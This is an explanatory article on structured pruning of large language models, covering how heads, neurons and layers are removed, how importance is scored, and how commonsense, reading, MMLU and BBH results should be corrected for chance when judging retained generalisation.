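# Structured pruning and zero-shot generalisation in large language models

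## What is structured pruning, and what counts as keeping zero-shot generalisation?

Structured pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting whole units, such as attention heads, neurons or entire layers. The motive for pruning large language models is to make them cheaper to run, since a pruned model needs less memory and less arithmetic for each word it produces. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights), which fill 350 gigabytes. *Compresso* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that running it takes at least five A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor.

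Large language models are appealing because they are general. One set of weights can answer a chemistry question and follow the plot of a story without separate training for either. A pruned model that has lost this generality is much less useful than its size suggests. Judging the loss requires stating the pruning ratio, which is the share of parameters removed, and comparing the pruned model with the original, or dense, model.

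### What disappears with each unit

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The length of that list is called the hidden dimension, and it stays the same from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes the list x, computes a correction f(x), and adds the two to get x + f(x).

Two blocks produce the correction. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has several parallel heads, each with its own slice of four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list into a longer list of intermediate values, called neurons, and reduces the result back to the hidden dimension.

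*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes which weights are removed along with a head or a neuron. Removing a head removes its slices of all four attention matrices. Removing a neuron removes one row of the matrix that shortens the list again, plus the matching parts of the two matrices that feed it. In both cases the layer still receives and returns lists of the same length as before, so the other layers need no change. Hidden dimensions are harder to remove because every layer adds to the same list, so a position deleted in one layer must be deleted in all of them. Guo and colleagues therefore make a single choice for the whole model. A whole layer is the easiest to remove because, as *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) explains, the list passes through unchanged without f(x).

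These units differ greatly in size. LLaMA-7B, the open model from Meta that many early pruning papers used, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 neurons. Those dimensions give the following counts.

| Unit deleted | What goes with it | Parameters lost in LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | One row or column in each of three feed-forward matrices | about 12,000 |
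| One hidden dimension | One row or column in every matrix of every layer | about 1.6 million |
| One attention head | Its slices of four attention matrices in one layer | about 2.1 million |
| One layer | All its heads and neurons | about 202 million |

At a pruning ratio of 20%, LLaMA-7B loses either just under seven of its 32 layers or about 110,000 of its 352,000 neurons. Researchers call the removal of layers depth pruning, and the removal of heads, neurons or hidden dimensions width pruning. *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) notes that depth pruning can only remove whole layers, while width pruning can remove individual neurons. Neurons account for about two-thirds of the weights in each LLaMA-7B layer, which is partly why some methods, including the one in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), don't prune attention.

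Deleting a unit cleanly requires finding everything attached to it. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) automates this search with an algorithm that starts from one neuron, adds any other neuron whose only input or only output is already in the group, and repeats until it finds no more. The method then keeps or deletes the whole group, because deleting only part of it would leave matrices whose dimensions don't match.

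### Why structure matters on ordinary hardware

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every matrix the same size. It can target the least useful weights wherever they are. But a graphics processor normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a matrix that is half zeros takes about as long to process as a full one.

N:M pruning, also called semi-structured pruning, is a compromise between structured and unstructured pruning that keeps N weights in every group of M neighbours. The usual pattern is 2:4, which NVIDIA's processors have supported since the Ampere generation. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), the hardware stores the remaining weights with a small index of their positions and skips the multiplications by zero, which in principle nearly doubles throughput. *Mostly Text, Smart Visuals* (2026) gives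 figures for language models that are commonly 1.2 to 1.6 times in practice.

The 2:4 pattern also fixes the share of zeros at exactly half, which can be far too much. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, from 54% to 15%. Milder patterns such as 6:8 do less damage, but the chips don't support them natively and process the matrix as if it were dense. Shao and colleagues used specialised software to rewrite a 6:8 matrix as overlapping 2:4 pieces, and measured a speed-up of 1.33 times.

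Structured pruning avoids the problem because it leaves an ordinary dense matrix with fewer rows or columns. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-7B, which cut the parameter count from 6.74 to 5.39 billion and memory use by a fifth. Running time fell by only 11%, from 69.3 to 61.5 seconds.

The drawback of structured pruning is a loss of accuracy, because removing a whole head or layer removes its useful weights along with the useless ones. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that, without further training, structured methods are more prone to accuracy drops than unstructured ones. Results from unstructured pruning are therefore weak evidence about how a structurally pruned model will behave.

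### How researchers test a pruned model

A zero-shot test gives the model a question with no worked examples, while a few-shot test puts a handful of solved examples before the question. Neither changes the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt can leave the task unclear, especially to a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages, and found that prompts with five examples gave consistently informative scores. A fall in a zero-shot score may therefore reflect lost knowledge or a lost ability to infer the task from the prompt.

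Pruning papers use the term "zero-shot generalisation" loosely. Guo and colleagues, for instance, test commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension with no examples in the prompt, MMLU with five and BBH with three, and treat all four as evidence of generalisation. Calling this generalisation is reasonable because the models are not pruned for any one of these tests, but only the first two are zero-shot.

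The cheapest check of a pruned model is perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts held-out text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and lower is better. A dense model and its pruned copy split text into the same tokens, so their perplexities are comparable. Unrelated models may split text differently, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. A more serious problem is that a model can have reasonable perplexity but perform poorly on actual questions, a pattern Guo and colleagues cite for models compressed with the help of ordinary web text.

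Most of the questions are multiple choice and are usually scored without the model writing an answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school science question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The evaluation software appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

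This rule disadvantages long options, since every extra token lowers the total. If one option is a single token with probability 0.1 and another is three tokens with probability 0.4 each, the total log-probabilities are −2.30 and −2.75, so the short option wins. Dividing each total by the number of tokens leaves the short option at −2.30 but raises the long one to −0.92, so the long option wins. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes several such corrections, including dividing by length in bytes and subtracting the option's log-probability when the question is absent. The LLM-Pruner and Compresso teams both used Biderman and colleagues' software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness.

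These choices change scores considerably. The dense LLaMA-7B scores 73% on HellaSwag in the LLM-Pruner paper and 57% in the Compresso paper. Guo and colleagues warn that the two papers use different metrics and that software versions also differ. The share of performance a pruned model retains should never be calculated from a pruned score in one paper and a dense score in another.

The alternative is to list the options in the prompt and score only the letters A, B, C and D, as MMLU does. The model then also has to connect each answer with its label. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on the harder ARC questions both ways. It scored 38% when the software compared the answer texts and 27% when it compared letters, which is close to blind guessing. Mistral-7B scored 50% on texts and 72% on letters. So if pruning damages a model's handling of letters, its MMLU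 score can fall towards chance even though it retains much of the underlying knowledge.

### The benchmarks and their guessing levels

Four families of tests recur in this literature. The guessing level in the table is the score that random choice would earn on average.

| Family | Test | What the model has to choose | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | PIQA | The sensible way to reach an everyday physical goal | 50% |
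| Commonsense | WinoGrande | Which of two candidates fills a blank | 50% |
| Commonsense | StoryCloze | The right ending for a very short story | 50% |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a scene | 25% |
| Commonsense | ARC (easy and challenge) | The answer to a school science question | about 25% |
| Commonsense | OpenBookQA | The answer to an elementary science question | 25% |
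| Reading comprehension | BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage | 50% |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | The answer to an exam question on a passage | 25% |
| Knowledge | MMLU | The answer to a question from one of 57 subjects | 25% |
| Hard reasoning | BBH | Varies over 23 tasks | roughly 25–30% |

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that always giving the more common answer scores 62% on the benchmark. A pruned model that always gives that answer will therefore look clearly better than chance, even if it can no longer understand the passages.

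BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a selection of tasks from a much larger collection. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the organisers mainly chose tasks on which no language model of the time had beaten the average human rater. They range from sarcasm detection to tracking shuffled objects. The score expected from random guessing is uncertain because the tasks differ so much. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists 19 subtasks in a multiple-choice version, with 2 to 19 options each. Random guessing would score about 30% on average across these subtasks. The original 23 tasks include some with free-form answers, such as sorting words, where guessing scores almost nothing, so the average drops to about a quarter.

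None of these tests is hard for the best current models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company dropped HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC from its public ranking of open models after scores reached the human baseline. This matters less for pruning, where the relevant measure is the difference between the scores of a dense model and its pruned copy. A test on which the dense model does well leaves plenty of room to see a fall.

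### Two ways to measure what survives

The retention figures in pruning papers are mostly raw ratios:

raw retention = pruned score / dense score

Ma and colleagues' headline figure of 94.97% at a 20% pruning ratio is of this kind, as are the percentages in *Compresso*. The weakness of the raw ratio is that it gives credit for guessing. Chance-corrected retention removes that credit:

chance-corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (dense score − chance)

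Chance-corrected retention is 100% when pruning causes no loss and 0% when the pruned model's score falls to the level of blind guessing. If a dense model scores 60% and its pruned copy scores 55%, raw retention is 92% on any test. On a two-option test such as PIQA, where chance is 50%, the pruned model keeps 5 of the dense model's 10 points above chance, so chance-corrected retention is 50%. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, it keeps 30 of 35 points, or 86%.

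Averaging over several tests does not fix the problem. The seven tests that the LLM-Pruner paper classes as commonsense, including BoolQ, have a mean guessing level of about 36%, and the dense LLaMA-7B averages 63% on them in that paper. A model that only guessed would still have a raw retention of about 56%.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses the same chance-corrected formula to measure how well models withstand corrupted data. Hugging Face and Qian and colleagues rescale single scores as (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. Dividing a pruned model's rescaled score by the dense model's gives chance-corrected retention, since the denominators cancel. This may not hold if either score is below chance, because some versions of the rescaling set such scores to zero.

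Correcting for chance makes the retention ratio unstable when the dense model scores barely above chance, because the denominator is then tiny. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, as large as the pruned model's whole margin above chance in the invented example. *AuditKIT* (2026) evaluated three pruned Llama models on 100 BoolQ questions and found that retention ratios did not fall steadily as pruning became more severe. The dense model's absolute scores had not been kept and may have been near chance, so the ratios are weak evidence about the effects of pruning. Retention figures should be reported with both the dense and pruned scores.

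### Averages, single abilities and unseen tasks

A claim that a pruned model "keeps its performance" may mean that it keeps its average score, all of its abilities, or its performance on tasks that weren't used in pruning. People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of the others.

An average score is the easiest standard to establish and the least demanding. A gain on one test can hide a loss on another, and an ability that no test covers doesn't affect the average, so a stable average doesn't show that the model has kept every ability. The title of *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), a paper on width pruning in Llama-3.2, gives one example of how pruning can affect abilities differently. Even for a single question, the result can depend on the format. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a pruned model that picked the right date for the discovery of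 the Azores from a list but gave a wrong one when it had to write the answer.

Cross-task generalisation is performance on tasks that had no role in pruning or retraining. Ma and colleagues distinguish their task-agnostic aim, which is to keep all of a model's abilities, from the older task-specific practice of tuning a model on one dataset and compressing it for that purpose. A model compressed in the older way may do very well on its own task, but that score doesn't measure its performance on others. Judging generality therefore requires checking both the calibration data, which researchers run through the model to estimate which units matter, and the data for recovery training, which is meant to repair the damage from pruning. For LLaMA-7B, Ma and colleagues calibrated on ten short extracts from a corpus of books, then trained the pruned model on about 50,000 examples of instructions with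 responses. Neither set was built around the seven commonsense tests, but the recovery examples give the model practice in answering requests, so some of the score after recovery may come from new learning rather than ability retained from the dense model.

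## How does a pruning method decide what to remove, and where does data enter?

Most pruning methods give every unit an importance score, which estimates how much worse the model would perform without it, and delete the units with the lowest scores. The simplest score, the size of a unit's weights, requires no data but works badly on large language models. When Ma and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-7B this way, perplexity on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 12.6 to 582. Deleting units at random raised it only to 27.5. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found a similar failure in unstructured pruning, where removing the smallest weights from OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, preserved accuracy only up to 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%.

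Better methods therefore run calibration data through the model, where they can measure activations and loss. Activations are the numbers each layer receives and returns. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token (perplexity is its exponential). Differentiating the loss gives a gradient for each weight, which measures how fast the loss changes with that weight. Activations depend on the text the model reads, while the loss also depends on the correct continuation.

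Calibration sets are usually small. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, follow earlier work in using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in total. They note that most methods take calibration text from C4, a large collection of English web pages.

### Scores based on the loss

The most direct way to score a weight is to set it to zero, run the text again and see how much the loss changes. Nobody can afford to do this for each of LLaMA-7B's 6.7 billion weights, so loss-based methods use a Taylor expansion, which predicts the result from the slope and curvature of the loss at the current weights. For a weight w with gradient g and second derivative h:

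loss without w ≈ loss − g × w + ½ × h × w²

importance of w = |g × w − ½ × h × w²|

If w is 0.5, g is 0.02 and h is 0.04, the first term is 0.01, the second is 0.005, and the importance is 0.005. Because the importance is an absolute value, a weight also scores highly if removing it would lower the loss.

Older pruning research usually dropped the first term, because the gradient is close to zero at the end of training. Ma and colleagues keep it in LLM-Pruner on the grounds that their calibration text does not come from the model's training data. A small sample of the training data would also have a nonzero gradient, because the gradients cancel out only over the whole training set.

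The second term is harder to compute. The full matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. Ma and colleagues use only its diagonal and approximate that from squared gradients, an estimate known as the Fisher information:

importance of w ≈ |g × w − ½ × Σ (g_j × w)²|

Here g_j is the gradient on the jth calibration extract, so the whole score requires nothing beyond gradients.

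A unit contains many weights, so LLM-Pruner adds up the scores of all the coupled weights that would be removed together, about 12,000 for one neuron in LLaMA-7B. Ma and colleagues also describe multiplying the scores instead, taking the highest, or using only the scores from the last matrix in the group.

Adding the products of gradient and weight (g × w) before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative effects cancel. With 20% of LLaMA-7B removed and no retraining, this version averaged 53.3% on the seven commonsense tests, while taking the absolute value for each weight before adding gave 56.7%. A version that also used second-order information scored almost the same, at 56.8%.

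The ten BookCorpus extracts used for these decisions total 1,280 tokens, less than half a percent of the usual amount. They affect what the method removes through both the activations and the correct next tokens, because the gradient depends on both.

*The LLM Surgeon* (2023) uses a fuller estimate of the loss curvature to predict how much removing a row or column of a weight matrix will raise the loss. The method removes rows and columns over several rounds and adjusts the remaining weights after each round to limit the increase in loss.

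### Scores based on activations

Activation-based methods don't use gradients. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an unstructured one called Wanda. The paper's motivating example is a neuron whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 1, but x₁ is usually about 100 and x₂ about 1. Pruning by weight size removes w₁, which changes the output by about 10, while removing w₂ would change it by only about 1.

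Inputs this uneven do occur in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest. This is probably a large part of why pruning by weight size fails. Wanda's score takes the inputs into account:

score of W_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over all calibration tokens. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of weights for every output. The calibration data affects the result only through ‖X_j‖, a single number per input.

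Structured pruning requires a score for a whole column of weights. All the weights in column j multiply the same input, so squaring Wanda's scores and adding them up gives ‖W_j‖² × ‖X_j‖², where W_j is the column. In the last matrix of the feed-forward block, each column belongs to one neuron. In the output matrix of LLaMA-7B's attention block, each head has 128 neighbouring columns. (Papers that write the multiplication the other way round call these rows.)

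An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, built a structured version of Wanda, called Wanda-sp, to compare with their own method, FLAP. FLAP relies on the observation that some inputs barely vary across the calibration text. A constant input makes a constant contribution to the output, so a bias, which is a fixed number added to each output, can replace it. The score measures how much an input varies around its average:

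score of column j = variance of X_j × ‖W_j‖²

added bias = sum over removed columns of W_j × average of X_j

Suppose two weight columns have equal norms. The first column's input takes the values 9.9, 10 and 10.1, and the second's takes −1, 0 and 1. The input norms ‖X_j‖ are 17.3 and 1.4, so a Wanda-style score removes the second column. The input variances are 0.01 and 1, so FLAP removes the first column and adds its weights, multiplied by the average input of 10, to the bias. This correction is only as accurate as the average, which is estimated from the calibration text.

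FLAP's raw scores vary greatly in size between layers, so An and colleagues subtract each layer's mean score and divide by its standard deviation before ranking all the units together. Ranking them together lets some layers lose more units than others. With half of LLaMA-7B removed, perplexity on WikiText2 was 31.8 for FLAP and 366 for Wanda-sp. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the score, the bias or the ranking, because FLAP changes all three.

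### Reconstructing each layer's output

Layer-wise reconstruction turns pruning into a regression problem. For each weight matrix W, it looks for pruned weights W′ that reproduce the dense layer's output as closely as possible:

minimise ‖WX − W′X‖²

X holds the layer's inputs, with one column per calibration token. If δ is the change to one row of weights, the error for that row is δHδᵀ, where H = XXᵀ. Up to a factor of two, H is the Hessian of the layer's own error, and it is far smaller than the Hessian of the whole model's loss. Its diagonal entries are ‖X_j‖², and its other entries are the inner products between pairs of input features across the calibration tokens.

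Because the error is exactly quadratic, there is a formula for the cheapest way to remove a weight w_m:

error = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

change to the row = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × column m of H⁻¹

The formulas come from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s. For example, a row might have two weights, both equal to 1, whose inputs are closely correlated, so that H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second causes an error of 1. Using the formulas to raise the second weight to 1.9 reduces the error to 0.19.

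Sun and colleagues show that if the off-diagonal entries of H are ignored, the error in this method becomes w_m² × ‖X_m‖², the square of Wanda's score. Wanda therefore leaves out the repair as well as the correlations between inputs.

SparseGPT, an unstructured method, makes the calculation practical for very large models. An exact solution would require a separate matrix inverse for each row, because each row loses different weights. Frantar and Alistarh instead process the columns in a fixed order and adjust only the weights in columns not yet processed, so all the rows can share one sequence of inverses. This let them prune models of about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. Current work such as *SpenseGPT* builds on the same objective.

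Kurtic, Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *ZipLM*, extended the approach to structured pruning, where every row must lose the same columns. For a set of columns S, such as those of one attention head, the score adds the errors of all the rows:

score of S = Σ over rows i of W_i,S × ((H⁻¹)_S,S)⁻¹ × W_i,Sᵀ

ZipLM removes one structure at a time, then repairs the remaining weights and recalculates their scores, because a deletion can make the remaining weights more important. In the two-weight example, both weights start with a score of 0.19, so a method that scored them only once might delete both, giving a total error of 3.8. After the first deletion and repair, the other weight's score rises to 3.61. ZipLM also measures how long each block takes to run on the intended hardware, and weighs the error from a deletion against the time it saves.

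*SlimGPT* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the formulas to prune LLaMA models in about an hour, using a few hundred samples of general text. It scores whole attention heads together. For neurons, it saves time by deleting columns in batches, starting with 1,024 at a time and ending with 8.

SlimGPT also tests a weakness of pruning layer by layer. It prunes only the first layer of LLaMA-7B, by 25%, 50% or 75%, and measures how far the outputs of later layers differ from the original model's. The error grows with depth, and rises more than proportionally as more of the first layer is removed. SlimGPT therefore prunes early layers less than late ones.

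### Learning which units to keep

Learned-mask methods train the choice of units directly. They multiply each unit's output by a gate z, where 0 removes the unit and 1 keeps it, and search for gate values that keep the loss low while using few units. The number of nonzero gates, called the L0 norm, changes in whole steps, so ordinary gradient-based training can't reduce it.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random during training. Their hard-concrete distribution produces a gate in four steps, shown here with the constants that Guo and colleagues use in Compresso:

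1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), with β = 2/3.
3. Stretch the result: s′ = 1.2 × s − 0.1.
4. Set z to s′, but replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is the number that training adjusts for each gate. Stretching the range and cutting off its ends makes exact zeros and ones common. The probability that a gate stays open also has a simple formula:

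P(z > 0) = sigmoid(log α + 1.6)

The gate is closed in about 17% of draws when log α is 0 and about 92% when log α is −4. Adding up each gate's probability of being open gives the expected number of remaining units, which changes smoothly with α and so can be trained.

A penalty then fixes the final size. *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* (2019) used an augmented Lagrangian for this purpose, and Guo and colleagues adopt the same form:

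penalty = λ₁ × (ŝ − S) + λ₂ × (ŝ − S)²

Guo and colleagues call ŝ the sparsity, but in their formula it is the expected share of parameters that remain. S is the target for ŝ, so a 20% pruning ratio corresponds to S = 0.8. During training, the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ change to increase the penalty for missing the target.

Compresso learns its gates together with low-rank adapters (LoRA). These leave each original weight matrix W frozen and add a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. For LLaMA-7B, Compresso trains 4.19 million adapter parameters and 0.35 million gates. The training data consists of 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and Guo and colleagues also tell the model in a prompt that it is being pruned. The data influences both the gates and the adapters at every training step, so it can affect the result far more than in a single round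 of scoring.

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) used much broader data. They pruned LLaMA2-7B with 0.4 billion tokens from RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's original training data that includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Separate penalties for the numbers of layers, heads, neurons and hidden dimensions gave the model an exact shape chosen in advance. Xia and colleagues trained all the weights along with the masks, and this pruning ran about five times slower than ordinary training.

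Training only the gates takes less compute. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, train them on fewer than 30 million tokens. They object to the hard-concrete distribution because it makes the gates random during training but fixed in the finished model, so training optimises a slightly different model from the one people will use. Their gates are deterministic and can take any value from zero upwards, while the size penalty gradually approaches a count of the open gates. At the end they multiply the gates into the weights, which rescales the surviving units but leaves them otherwise unchanged.

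### Removing layers that change little

Depth pruning often uses a much simpler score. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measure how much a layer changes the list of numbers passing through it:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

Men and colleagues score each layer by subtracting from 1 the cosine similarity between its input and output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that changes little has a score near zero. They average the scores over tokens from PG19, a collection of books, and delete the layers with the lowest averages. The method needs no gradients and leaves the other layers unchanged.

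Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare the input and output of a whole block of consecutive layers. They convert cosine similarity into an angle:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

They measure the distance only at the last token of each sequence, because only that position has access to the entire text, and remove the block with the smallest distance. They reason that deleting a layer loses the correction it adds and also alters the input to every later layer. If the correction was small, those inputs should change little. Deleting an early layer alters the input to more layers, so deep layers should be safer to remove.

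Gromov and colleagues recommend computing the similarity score on general pretraining text for the greatest generality, but suggest using examples from the task if the model will be fine-tuned for it. They also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring anything. After a small amount of retraining, this worked nearly as well as using the similarity score. Calibration data may therefore add little to the choice of layers when the model is retrained after pruning.

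*FinerCut* (2024) notes that cosine similarity treats two vectors as identical if they point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ. A layer that doubled every number in its input would therefore have a Block Influence of zero. *FinerCut* instead measures how the model's final output changes, and considers distances that take length into account.

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, merge layers instead of simply deleting them. They add the differences between a layer's weights and those of the next few layers to the first layer, then discard the others. They accept a merger if the model's final internal representation stays similar enough to the dense model's, which they check on ten Wikipedia sentences for Llama 2. *Speech Block Influence* (2026) applies similarity scoring to language models that process speech.

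### Local and global objectives

Local pruning tries to preserve the output of each layer separately, while global pruning considers the effect on the whole model. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *From Local to Global*, write the two objectives as follows, where M is a mask that selects the weights to keep and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry:

local, for each layer ℓ: minimise ‖W_ℓX_ℓ − (M_ℓ ⊙ W′_ℓ)X_ℓ‖²

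global: minimise the change in loss between the full model's output and the pruned model's output

This difference determines how a task can influence what gets removed. Suppose the calibration text is the earlier question about the Earth's core, followed by the answer "iron". A layer-wise method keeps the pruned layer's output for each token close to the dense layer's output. Changing the answer to "magma" would not change the activations for the question, because the model processes text from left to right. The answer has activations too, but the method would reproduce them in the same way for either answer, so it could not use the fact that "iron" is correct.

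The squared error also treats errors of the same size equally, even though one might make the model choose the wrong answer while later layers cancel out another.

The gradient of the next-token loss, by contrast, depends on the probability of "iron", so changing the answer to "magma" changes the gradient throughout the network, including the contributions from the question. Wang and colleagues use this by replacing the ordinary loss with one designed for a task, such as the margin between right and wrong answers. The score is then |g × w|, where g is the gradient of the task's loss. They report that local methods gained little from task-specific text, as one would expect from this argument.

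An objective for the whole model can be computed without the right answer. *FinerCut* and *LaCo* both compare the pruned model's final output or representation with the dense model's, so the target is the dense model's behaviour, even where it is wrong.

The words "local" and "global" can also describe whether units are ranked within a layer or across the whole model. LLM-Pruner calculates its scores from the loss of the whole model, but, as Ling and colleagues point out, it spares the first and last layers and removes a consistent share from those in between. FLAP calculates its scores within individual layers but ranks them across the whole model. The two meanings of "local" and "global" help explain why Wang and colleagues discuss LLM-Pruner under both headings.

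Local methods need less compute because they can process one layer at a time without gradients, but their errors can build up through the network. Global scores become less reliable when a fifth of the model is removed at once, because a Taylor estimate is most reliable for small changes and each score is calculated with the rest of the model intact. Wang and colleagues therefore prune in small steps and recalculate the scores each time. *Wanda++* (2025) falls between local and global methods, adding gradients from one region of the network to Wanda's score.

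The table compares the main families. The last column refers to changes made during pruning, not to any recovery training afterwards.

| Method family | Data used | What is optimised or scored | Do surviving weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based score (Ma and colleagues) | Ten 128-token book extracts, including the correct next tokens | Estimated change in the whole model's loss | No |
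| Activation score (Sun and colleagues) | 128 sequences of web text, used only for activations | Size of each weight's contribution to its layer's output | No |
| Fluctuation score (An and colleagues) | Calibration samples, used only for activations | Variation in each input, weighted by its column of weights | No, but the layer gains a bias |
| Layer-wise reconstruction (Frantar and Alistarh; Kurtic and colleagues; Ling and colleagues) | Usually a few hundred samples or fewer, used only for activations | Squared error in each layer's output | Yes |
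| Masks trained with weights or adapters (Guo and colleagues; Xia and colleagues) | 52,000 instructions with responses, or 0.4 billion tokens of broad text | Next-token loss plus a size penalty | Yes |
| Masks trained alone (Huang and colleagues) | Under 30 million tokens, including the correct next tokens | Next-token loss plus a size penalty | Only by rescaling |
| Layer similarity (Men and colleagues; Gromov and colleagues) | Unlabelled text, or examples from a chosen task | Similarity between the input and output of a layer or block | No |
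| Layer merging (Yang and colleagues) | About ten plain sentences | Similarity to the dense model's final representation | Yes |

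## How well do commonsense, reading comprehension, MMLU and BBH scores survive?

Guo and colleagues' October 2023 test of Compresso is the one that covers all four benchmark families on the same pruned models. They cut LLaMA-7B to 5.4, 5.0 and 4.5 billion parameters, pruning ratios of about 20%, 26% and 33%. They trained for nine passes over the 52,000 GPT-4-written instruction examples. They did no pruning in the first pass, shrank the model gradually over the next four, refined the masks at the final size for two more, and used the last two for ordinary fine-tuning. For comparison, they pruned the same model to the same sizes with LLM-Pruner's official code and fine-tuned the results for two passes.

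The table gives the average scores, with chance-corrected retention in brackets. Random guessing scores 35.7% on the seven commonsense tests, 37.5% on the two reading tests, 25% on MMLU and roughly 25% on BBH.

| Family | Dense LLaMA-7B | Method | 5.4B | 5.0B | 4.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 62.19 | Compresso | 60.09 (92%) | 57.05 (81%) | 55.94 (76%) |
| | | LLM-Pruner | 59.14 (88%) | 56.37 (78%) | 53.73 (68%) |
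| Reading comprehension | 57.73 | Compresso | 60.35 (113%) | 56.58 (94%) | 52.52 (74%) |
| | | LLM-Pruner | 48.92 (56%) | 48.93 (57%) | 47.70 (50%) |
| MMLU | 36.80 | Compresso | 31.90 (58%) | 27.68 (23%) | 25.92 (8%) |
| | | LLM-Pruner | 24.86 (none) | 23.22 (none) | 23.85 (none) |
| BBH | 32.34 | Compresso | 31.47 (about 88%) | 31.27 (about 85%) | 28.25 (about 44%) |
| | | LLM-Pruner | 28.97 (about 54%) | 26.46 (about 20%) | 24.67 (none) |

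Correcting for guessing changes the MMLU result most. LLaMA-7B scores 36.80, only 11.8 points above guessing, and the pruned 5.4B model scores 31.90, which keeps 6.9 of those points, or 58%. Guo and colleagues write that the pruned model keeps 87% of LLaMA-7B's capability, but that is the ratio of the raw scores. The 5.4B model keeps about three-quarters of the dense model's margin over guessing in the humanities, half in the social sciences and a third in science and mathematics. The 4.5B model keeps almost none of that margin in any subject group except the miscellaneous one.

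LLM-Pruner's models score at chance on MMLU at all three sizes, even though the largest keeps 88% of its commonsense margin. Commonsense tests alone would not have revealed this. The MMLU scores don't show whether the models have lost the knowledge or can no longer match an answer to its letter.

BoolQ, one of the two reading tests, shows a similar failure. LLM-Pruner scores 63.2%, 63.5% and 62.7% on it at the three sizes, while the dense model scores 75.2%. Always giving the more common answer would score 62%. The pruned models may not have done that, but their scores are no evidence that they used the passages. The 5.4B model keeps only 9% of the dense model's margin over 62%. On RACE it keeps 63% of the margin over guessing, so it hasn't lost reading comprehension altogether.

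The BBH figures are the least certain of the four. Dense LLaMA-7B scores only 32.34%, so a small error in the assumed score for random guessing changes retention a lot. If guessing earned 30% instead of 25%, Compresso's retention at 5.4B would fall from 88% to 63%. BBH may look robust mainly because LLaMA-7B did so poorly on it before pruning.

### How much of Compresso's result comes from pruning?

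Compresso's 5.4B model beats the dense model on reading comprehension by 2.6 points, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that LLaMA has many redundant weights for reading. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model had nine passes of instruction tuning, while the dense model had none. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an unpruned LLaMA-7B tuned on the same 52,000 examples, which would be a fair baseline.

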